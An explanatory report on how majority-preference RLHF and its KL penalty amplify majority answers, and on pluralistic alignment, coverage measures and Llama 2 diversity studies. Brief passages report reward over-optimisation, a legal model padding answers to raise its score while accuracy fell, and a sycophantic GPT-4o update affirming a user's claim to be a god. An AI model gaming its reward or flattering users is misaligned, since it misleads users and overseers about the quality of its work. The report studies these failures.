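# Diversity-aware alignment of language models and majority-preference RLHF: coverage of viewpoints against response quality

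## What do RLHF and coverage of viewpoints mean?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first pretrain a base model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to make an assistant that answers questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of this second stage. People compare pairs of answers, and training moves the model towards the sort of answer they chose. On political and moral questions, people choose differently, and more careful rating will not make them agree. The usual practice, majority-preference RLHF, pools all the comparisons and fits one scoring model to them. Diversity-aware alignment covers any method whose objective, reward or data explicitly favours a range of views or answers. It is hard to settle whether that range lowers answer quality, because "range" and "quality" can each mean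 several things.

### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model of the kind RLHF starts from, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

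The classic RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained the base model, GPT-3, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised tuning. The contractors then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores any answer to predict human preference. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues noted that this fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not equate those preferences with human values in general. Recipes in 2026 use many more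 rounds and add training on tasks with checkable answers, but Lambert still organises the preference stage around these steps.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

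Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula does not account for who chose which answer. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick the first answer. The fitted gap is one point whether every rater leans mildly that way or 73 hold firmly to one political position and 27 to its opposite. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting the average preference treats variation between people as noise, when it carries information about what they value.

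With the reward model in hand, training pursues the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- π is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.
- D is the collection of prompts, and 𝔼 stands for an average, over prompts x from D and over the answers y that the model generates.
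- π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised tuning.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model favours answers that the reference model rarely gave.
- β is the price of each unit of divergence. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small β lets it chase reward.

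The whole second term is the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training text, and without the penalty the language model could lose its variety and produce only a single high-scoring answer.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts its typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model gives four possible answers 25% probability each, moving to 97% on one and 1% on each of the others produces a KL divergence of about 1.22. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this move is 0.12 points of reward. If the favoured answer scores one point above the rest, the same move raises the average reward by 0.72 points. With these numbers, the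 penalty does little to prevent preference collapse, in which nearly all probability goes to one answer although many raters preferred another.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, also recurs in the research. It pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on the stored comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

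Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), still uses reinforcement learning but samples a group of answers to each prompt, 64 in the original experiments. It scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, then makes the above-average answers more likely.

### Three ways of showing many views

Slocum and colleagues open with a multiple-choice question on the best way to reduce income inequality: (A) a higher minimum wage, (B) wider access to education and job training, (C) a universal basic income or (D) lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. They imagine a survey in which 55% of people choose A, 20% B, 15% C and 10% D. A model that puts 99% of its probability on A will almost always give the most popular answer and rarely give the answers chosen by the other 45% of respondents.

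What it ought to do instead has at least three answers. Sorensen and colleagues define Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents the whole range of reasonable views; distributional pluralism, in which repeated answers match the proportions in a population; and steerable pluralism, in which the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. Applied to the inequality question, they look like this:

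| Model | One reply | A hundred replies |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all four policies and the case for each | All four policies every time |
| Distributional | Backs a single policy | About 55 back A, 20 B, 15 C and 10 D |
| Steerable, told to answer as a supporter of basic income | Backs C, with reasons that fit that outlook | Nearly all back C |
| Collapsed onto the largest group | Backs A | About 99 back A |

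The Overton model takes its name from a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if it has suggestive though inconclusive evidence behind it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for instance on safety. Applying this definition requires a cut-off. If the cut-off is 15% support, option D drops out of the inequality answer, and a three-policy answer counts as complete. If it is too low, the answer gives a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one, which is false balance. As one remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the answer report how much support each view has.

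Distributional pluralism suits a model that stands in for a population, for example to pilot a survey, but it suits factual questions badly. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have learned that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its replies. Developers must also choose which population to match, and a good overall match can hide poor matches within groups. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other back an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall 50% exactly.

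Steerability depends on the request, so it is little guide to what a person sees when they ask a question without specifying a perspective. A model told to speak for some group may also change its answer but merely produce a stereotype of that group, which is easily mistaken for steerability. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for evidence that the change moves the model towards what members of the group actually say.

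A single model may be unable to meet all three standards at once. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. In the table, for example, a model that presents four policies in every reply cannot also back A alone in 55 replies out of 100. A finding about one kind of pluralism is therefore weak evidence about another. Researchers have also studied the three kinds unequally. When Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature up to October 2026 by kind of pluralism and by the population whose views set the standard, they made 38 assignments, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton.

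### Coverage and validity

For an Overton answer, the natural measurement is a count. Let H be the set of views that people hold or regard as defensible on a question, and M the set of views in the model's output. Wu and Bodhwani define

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

where M ∩ H is the set of views found in both and the bars count the members of a set. Readers who know information retrieval will recognise recall and precision.

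On the inequality question, H has four members. An answer that recommends only a higher minimum wage has a coverage of 1/4 (25%) and a validity of 1/1 (100%). An answer that lists eight policies, the four from the survey and four more that no respondent supports or would defend, has a coverage of 4/4 (100%) and a validity of 4/8 (50%). Coverage alone would give this padded answer a perfect score, which is why Wu and Bodhwani insist on reporting both measures. They also want paraphrases merged before counting, because three wordings of the minimum-wage argument are still one view. Views have to be matched by meaning. If another language model does the matching, they recommend checking its decisions against people's, especially for views the model may have little information about.

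Coverage counts views and ignores how many people hold each, so the minimum-wage answer covers a quarter of the views but matches the choice of 55% of the people. The OvertonScore, a benchmark measure for current models, is based on coverage too, so interpreting its scores depends on how views are weighted. Coverage also depends on whether it is measured over one reply or many. A single reply from the distributional model covers 25% of the views, while a hundred of its replies together almost certainly cover all of them. The Overton model covers all of them in one reply, so a user who asks only once will notice the difference between the models.

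### What "quality" measures

Studies of the trade-off report quality in at least four ways. A reward-model score is the number a trained reward model gives an answer. An LLM-judge rating is a grade from another language model. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model's answers win, as judged by people or a language model. Human approval is the rating people give an answer.

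Slocum and colleagues measure response quality in two ways. They average a reward model's score over 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They also calculate a win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical and business queries, using GPT-4o mini to compare each answer with one from an older GPT-4. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, who preferred InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. The team left open how the model would perform on questions where people disagree about the right behaviour, which are the most important questions for this report.

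Training can improve a model on one measure and make it worse on another. RLHF made people prefer InstructGPT's answers more often, but it lowered the model's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training recovered much of the loss.

Training on a reward-model score is also risky because the score only predicts what people want, and training favors whatever raises it, including the reward model's mistakes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an example from a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. The training score rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 cases wrong that it had got right before training, while 4 changed from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and included more citations and legal jargon.

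This is usually called over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. As training moved the model away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, sometimes within the first pass through the data, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly and does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour a particular trait, such as length, that training can then exaggerate.

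Human approval is an imperfect measure of response quality. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy.

Even accuracy depends on how many attempts the model gets. Slocum and colleagues found that a training method that preserves more variety did worse than DPO on difficult school mathematics problems when each model had one attempt. It did 10% better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts per problem and any correct answer counted.

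An answer that sets out four policies on inequality is longer and sounds less assertive than one that picks a single policy. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that raters favour wordy answers and assertive ones, so the four-policy answer could be rated higher for its length and lower for its tone, regardless of the merit of the views in it.

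## Why would training on pooled preferences favour the majority's answer?

RLHF trains a model to earn a high average reward, which it can do most reliably by always giving the highest-scoring answer. If pooled ratings put the majority's answer even slightly ahead, only the KL penalty keeps the minority's answer in the model's output. A short calculation shows that, at the penalty strengths developers usually choose, the minority's answer appears far less often than raters prefer it. The calculation applies to whole answers, and one answer may contain more than one viewpoint. Researchers disagree about which part of the training causes the effect.

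### Reward without a penalty

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which 51% of raters prefer the first of two answers to a prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(51/49), or 0.04 points. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is the second answer's score plus 0.04q. This average is highest when q is 1, so the model maximises its reward by giving the first answer every time. The 49% who preferred the second answer make the gap smaller but don't change the model's behaviour, which would be the same with a gap of 4 points.

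Xiao and colleagues call this result almost trivial, since a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. But it means any variety in the trained model has to come from the penalty or from stopping training before the optimum.

### What the KL penalty leaves of the minority's answer

With the penalty, the optimum changes. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix a prompt x, and suppose that training shifts a tiny amount of probability onto an answer y. Per unit of probability, the objective gains

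$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)$$

The first term is the answer's reward, and the second is the extra penalty. At the optimum, this gain must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from an answer with a low gain to one with a high gain would improve the total. Setting the gain equal to a constant and solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

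where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, and training multiplies that by an exponential function of the reward.

Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model also makes the exponential of the reward gap equal to the raters' odds, p/(1−p), where p is the share who prefer the first answer. Together these give

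$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training amplifies the majority's advantage mainly because it raises the odds that raters prefer an answer to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues, who prove a version of this result for both RLHF and DPO, point out that the usual values of β make this exponent somewhere between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, an 80/20 split among raters means odds of 4 to 1. Since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A 55/45 split means odds of 1.22 to 1, which become 7.4 to 1 when raised to the tenth power, so the model gives the majority's answer about 88% of the time.

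The same formula gives these shares for the majority's answer. The reference model assigns both answers equal probability except in the last column, where the minority's answer is 10 times as likely as the majority's.

| Raters who prefer the answer | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 0.1, reference 10 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 98% | 60% | 51% | 13% |
| 55% | 100% | over 99.9999% | 88% | 55% | 43% |
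| 60% | 100% | over 99.9999% | 98% | 60% | 85% |
| 80% | 100% | over 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 80% | 99.999% |

Only the β = 1 column reproduces the raters' split. The result for the income inequality question, where raters split 55, 20, 15 and 10%, is similar to the 80/20 case. If the rewards match those shares and the reference model gives the four policies equally often, the minimum wage gets about 99.996% of replies at β = 0.1, and the other three policies share the rest.

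It is also hard to tell from such a model's answers how large the majority was. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat one, where the proportions matter. At β = 0.1, the model would suggest the more popular dish at least 98% of the time whether preferences were split 60/40 or 90/10.

Slocum and colleagues extend the point to choices that nobody cares about, such as which of two synonyms to use. They expect the optimal model to use one word nearly all the time, but this is true only if raters prefer that word at least slightly and the penalty is weak. If raters prefer one word 52% of the time, the optimal model uses it 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01. If raters are exactly tied, the two words keep their odds from the reference model at any β.

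### When the reference model outweighs the majority

In the last column of the table, a 55% majority's answer gets 43% of the replies, because the reference model is 10 times as likely to give the other answer and the raters' preferences favour the majority's answer by only 7.4 to 1. An 80% majority is easily large enough to overcome the same 10-to-1 disadvantage.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two answers are equally likely when β equals the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. If 55% of people prefer one answer and the reference model favours the other 10 to 1, that value is 0.20/2.30, or about 0.087. The majority's answer leads only if β is lower. In a simulation with two good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at about 0.132,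 and the leading answer did change as they lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10. Over much of its range, then, β determines which answer dominates, and the two share the output only near the tipping point.

If raters like two answers equally but the reference model rarely gives one of them, lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, does not make that answer more common relative to the other. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has a proof that if training with a KL penalty converges, any number of equally rewarded answers keep their starting proportions.

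Reference models can strongly favour one answer over another. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt in a preference dataset and compared their probabilities under two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Very often, one answer had nearly all of the reference model's combined probability for the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), so longer answers are generally far less likely. If each token has a probability of one half, 20 extra tokens make an answer about a million times less likely, which is enough to cancel an 80/20 preference at β = 0.1.

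This is better evidence about wordings than about viewpoints. People can express support for a basic income in many ways, and if raters score them all alike, their total probability under the reference model is what matters. Two viewpoints can have nearly equal totals even when individual texts differ in probability by a factor of a million.

### Why a perfect reward model does not remove the bias

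Earlier researchers often blamed skewed output on the reward model, either because one set of scores cannot represent groups that disagree or because the scores overfit a limited number of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues accept that reward models have these faults but show that the bias would remain without them. Their standard is "preference matching", under which a model gives each answer the probability that the rewards imply under the Bradley–Terry model. Even with the exact rewards assumed in the derivation above, the optimum meets this standard only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers equal probability.

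Xiao and colleagues illustrate the bias with people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a model that expresses the preference as 90 to 10. Even at β = 1, a reference model that already favours apples by 79 to 21 produces that shift. At β = 0.1, a reference model that gives both fruits equal probability would produce 99.98 to 0.02. No practical reference model gives all answers equal probability, since nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but they note that it cannot remove the bias entirely, because the target itself is biased.

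Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove the bias either. The f-divergences are a family of measures, including KL, of how much two probability distributions differ. Xiao and colleagues show that under any of them the reference model's probability still multiplies each answer's share, so a lopsided reference model still skews the result.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of KL penalty matters. The usual penalty, "reverse" KL, averages over the new model's answers. "Forward" KL averages over the reference model's answers, so the penalty rises steeply when the new model stops producing answers that the reference model produced. Some researchers blame reverse KL for collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes methods that minimise it as susceptible to collapse, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the alternatives a neglected remedy when training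 on tasks with checkable answers. Their reasoning draws on a textbook example in which a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two peaks. Reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this result depends on the bell curve's inflexibility. They argue that a flexible model can match both peaks under either measure, so the outcome depends on whether the target has two peaks.

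For a forward KL penalty, they derive this optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda-r(x,y)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. There is no exponential here, and the numbers are much less extreme. With β = 0.1 and an even reference, an 80% majority's answer takes 96.5% of replies, and a 55% majority's answer takes 81%. The model still overweights the majority, as Xiao and colleagues argue. But the 20% minority's answer appears about once in 29 replies, compared with once in a million under the usual penalty, so GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on other factors understates what the choice of divergence can do in this case.

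### Which part of the training is to blame?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term, because it does two jobs with one coefficient. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes out the split:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

H(π) is the entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. The other term is highest when the model concentrates on answers that are likely under the reference model. Because β multiplies both terms, raising it to get more variety also ties the model more tightly to the reference. Slocum and colleagues address this by weighting the two terms separately.

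Removing the penalty wouldn't help, since even a 51% majority's answer would then get all the probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* credits the penalty with preventing collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. That is correct, but the probability may be tiny, such as one in a million. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), lists maintaining diversity among the penalty's purposes, but elsewhere attributes mode collapse (output shrinking to a few answers) to penalties that are too strong. Under the formula, a stronger penalty moves the model towards the reference model, so it narrows the output only if the reference model is narrower than the model a weaker penalty would produce.

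GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective as a whole. The rewards, the reference model and the KL penalty together define a target distribution. The usual settings put nearly all of the target's probability on one answer, so a model that collapses has optimised the objective correctly. In their example, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus does not remove this exponential dependence on reward.

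They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which was more likely at the start. Under the formula, the two numbers should keep their original odds. The formula can therefore explain a model that almost always outputs 1 only if the starting odds were already extreme, and it cannot explain any run that settled on 2.

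Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for such runs. They look at how the probabilities change during training. When a model raises its average reward by following the gradient, the odds between two answers i and j change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. Each answer's probability multiplies its own update, so popular answers gain faster. Suppose that a model gives one good answer 60% of the time, an equally good one 30% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, and both good answers have an advantage of 0.1. The update is 0.06 for the common one and 0.03 for the other, so the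 common answer pulls further ahead although it is no better.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the expected-reward objective itself causes collapse and that the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had suggested that the update rule might contribute. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a simulated grid with four equally rewarded regions, and it put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The rewards gave no reason to favour that region, so the result supports their explanation of collapse.

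The claim that collapse does not depend on unequal rewards is overstated. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, by the paper's own equation, the odds do not change. The odds between two equally good answers drift only if there is also a worse answer. The equation also describes training on reward alone. A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, and the optimum derived above is where this pull balances the effect of the reward.

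Another explanation, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that people who compare answers systematically prefer familiar, typical text, so variety is already lost in the data before any algorithm runs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with identifying this "typicality bias" as a root cause. Even a mild bias would have a large effect. If two answers are equally good but 55% of raters choose the one with the more familiar wording, that preference alone gives it 88% of replies at β = 0.1. The reference model probably also produces the familiar wording more often, and if it does so by 2 to 1, the share rises to 94%. This explanation therefore relies on the same amplification as the others, but adds a reason for the majority to lean one way in the first place.

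Some narrowing happens without any preference data. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained small GPT models on samples of an artificial language of known diversity. Most of the models were less varied than the language, but those trained on the least data were more varied. A reference model may therefore be skewed before anyone rates an answer.

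These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest because they cover different parts of the process. The formula for the optimum describes the policy that training approaches, Sinha and colleagues describe what can happen before training reaches it, and typicality bias concerns the ratings used for training. When a population is clearly split on a political question, the amplification by 1/β is enough on its own to favour the majority's answer. The feedback during training matters most when rewards are nearly equal, because the optimum would then have preserved whatever variety the reference model had.

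### What the result assumes

Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact optimum. Neither assumption holds strictly, and the outcome may be worse when the first fails. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training in which answers are either valid or invalid and the model cannot represent the ideal mixture of valid ones. A small β then pushes the model towards the closest distribution it can represent, which repeats very few valid answers.

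The second assumption depends on how the training software applies the KL penalty. Training programs cannot compute the penalty exactly, so they estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimates, which developers can either subtract from the reward or add to the training loss. Of the four combinations, only subtracting the simpler estimate from the reward pushes the model in the right direction on average. The classic InstructGPT recipe also places its penalty in the reward. Adding the simpler estimate to the loss has no effect on average. GRPO's usual version adds the other estimate to the loss and does not optimise the intended objective. The exact percentages in the table are therefore a better guide to classic RLHF than to GRPO.

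DPO has the same optimum in theory, but its penalty works differently in practice. Raheja and Pochhi note that the penalty holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model during training, and that DPO tends to overfit when the recorded preferences are unanimous. Preferences look unanimous whenever only one person has compared a pair of answers. If p is 1, the odds p/(1−p) are infinite, and no value of β can offset them.

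The result also assumes that every vote reflects a genuine preference. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters in one widely used dataset disagree with each other 37% of the time, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. They suggest this error as one reason quality drops when their own method moves very close to proportional representation. If the 20% in an 80/20 split misread the answers, a model that follows the 80% corrects their mistakes, so whether amplifying the majority does harm depends on why people disagreed.

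Finally, the theorem predicts collapse onto one answer, but that answer can contain several viewpoints. For example, the inequality question could have a fifth option, the Overton reply, which sets out all four policies. If 55% of raters prefer it to the minimum-wage answer, and larger majorities prefer it to the other three, a model trained from an even reference gives this reply about 88% of the time with β = 0.1 and nearly always with β = 0.01. In the second case, its replies no longer vary as distributional pluralism requires, but almost all of them have 100% coverage. Whether raters would prefer the four-policy reply is an empirical question. The reference model also has to produce such replies often enough. If it gave the minimum-wage answer ten times as often as the four-policy reply, the trained model would give the four-policy reply only about 43% of the time with β = 0.1, even though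 most raters prefer it.

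## Does alignment training remove viewpoints or gather them into one answer?

Suppose a base model answers the income inequality question ten times, and its replies together recommend all four policies. After alignment training, the ten replies are almost identical. Three views have disappeared if every reply recommends only a higher minimum wage, but none have if every reply sets out all four policies. Most measures of diversity compare replies with one another, so they fall in both cases. Early studies treated the fall as a loss. In 2024, researchers working with Llama 2 argued that alignment had mostly gathered the useful content into longer answers. Their evidence is fairly good for two-sided questions and small models, but it doesn't show how well the longer answers represent each side.

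### Early evidence of a loss

An early test was *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, summarise it as finding that RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) note in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that supervised tuning had a smaller effect.

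*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined opinions, which Kirk's team did not study. It tested nine models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. Each model's score reflects how far that probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the survey results, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible. Against the answers of political moderates, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.79, and text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, scored 0.71. The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its choices resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. The drop was much smaller at AI21 Labs, where a feedback-tuned model scored 0.80 and the base model of the same size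 scored 0.81.

Sorensen and colleagues repeated the exercise with open models and an international set of survey questions. The distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of US respondents grew from 0.36 before alignment to 0.52 after it, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance also grew for both sizes of Llama 2. On *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, base models came closer than instruction-tuned models to human answers on questions that divide people, but instruction-tuned models did better where most people agree.

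That pattern suggests that the scoring favours evenly spread answers, which is one reason for caution about the base models' lead. Suppose people split 10, 40, 40 and 10% over a four-point scale. By Santurkar and colleagues' formula, a model that picks options at random scores 0.90, even though its answers contain no information about public opinion. A model that always picks the second option, which is as popular as any, scores 0.77. In their results, the highest score against moderates, 0.82, went to ada, the smallest base model and the only one that did not generally improve when prompted to imitate a particular group.

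Multiple-choice questions also prevent a model from gathering viewpoints into one answer, since it can pick only one option, even if its written answer might have been balanced. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would apply to free text. The results are strong evidence that text-davinci-003 had lost distributional pluralism, but they cannot show whether it had lost Overton pluralism.

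### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake and colleagues compared free-text answers from the 7-billion-parameter base model Llama 2 and its aligned counterpart, Llama 2 Chat. They used 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as "Is Pluto a planet?", and 50 open-ended ones, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" Each model answered every question five times. The team also ran the base model with URIAL, a prompt containing general instructions and three sample conversations, and included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

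The similarity score for two answers was the number of distinct word stems that appeared in both, divided by the number that appeared in at least one. If two answers have the same number of distinct stems, a score of 0.17 means that about 29% of each answer's stems also appear in the other, and a score of 0.36 means about 53% do. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Model | Word overlap between samples | Helpfulness | Average length in words |
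|---|---|---|---|---|
| 434 contested | Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 2.21 | 37 |
| | Llama 2 base with URIAL | 0.23 | 4.00 | 203 |
| | Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 412 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 4.37 | 98 |
| 50 open-ended | Llama 2 base | 0.11 | 3.08 | 149 |
| | Llama 2 base with URIAL | 0.24 | 4.34 | 261 |
| | Llama 2 Chat | 0.34 | 4.94 | 552 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | 4.90 | 355 |

Like the earlier studies, this one found that the aligned model's answers were better and more alike. Lake and colleagues then asked whether the base model's answers contained anything useful that the chat model had left out. They paired five base answers with each chat answer and measured the overlap in two ways. Lexical coverage was the same word-stem ratio as before. For semantic coverage, GPT-4 rated on a five-point scale how much of the base answer's information the chat answer contained. On the open-ended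 questions, base answers with a lot of new information tended to be unhelpful, and helpful base answers mostly repeated what was in the chat answer.

GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no. Llama 2 Chat gave both sides much more often, and its five answers to a question usually fell into the same category. In the Pluto example, the base model's whole answer is "Pluto is NOT a planet." The chat model explains the 2006 definition of a planet and why Pluto fails it, then adds that some astronomers dispute the definition.

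Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment reduced distributional pluralism but increased Overton pluralism. They attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to discarding poor answers and combining good ones.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether alignment had added anything the base model could not produce. They gave the base model sample conversations and a short summary of the chat model's answer. On contested questions, the closest of its five attempts had a word overlap of 0.31 with the chat answer, compared with 0.36 between two chat answers to the same question. They take this as evidence that alignment selects from what the base model can already write. The comparison favors the base model, since the summary included what to cover and only the best attempt counted; the average attempt scored 0.25. The URIAL results are more persuasive here because that prompt has no hints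 about the answer. URIAL raised helpfulness on the contested questions from 2.21 to 4.00 while overlap rose only to 0.23, so much of the quality improvement did not require answers as uniform as the chat model's.

### How much does the Llama 2 result prove?

Length is the most obvious difficulty. On the contested questions, a chat answer is 11 times as long as a base answer. All five base answers together come to 185 words, so an answer of 412 words has room for nearly everything in them, regardless of how alignment changed the model's range of views. Readers do benefit from the extra content, so the gain in Overton pluralism is real. But testing whether alignment makes a model more willing to give both sides would require comparing answers of similar length. Length doesn't explain the uniformity, however, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to these questions overlapped more than Llama 2 Chat's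 despite being less than a quarter as long.

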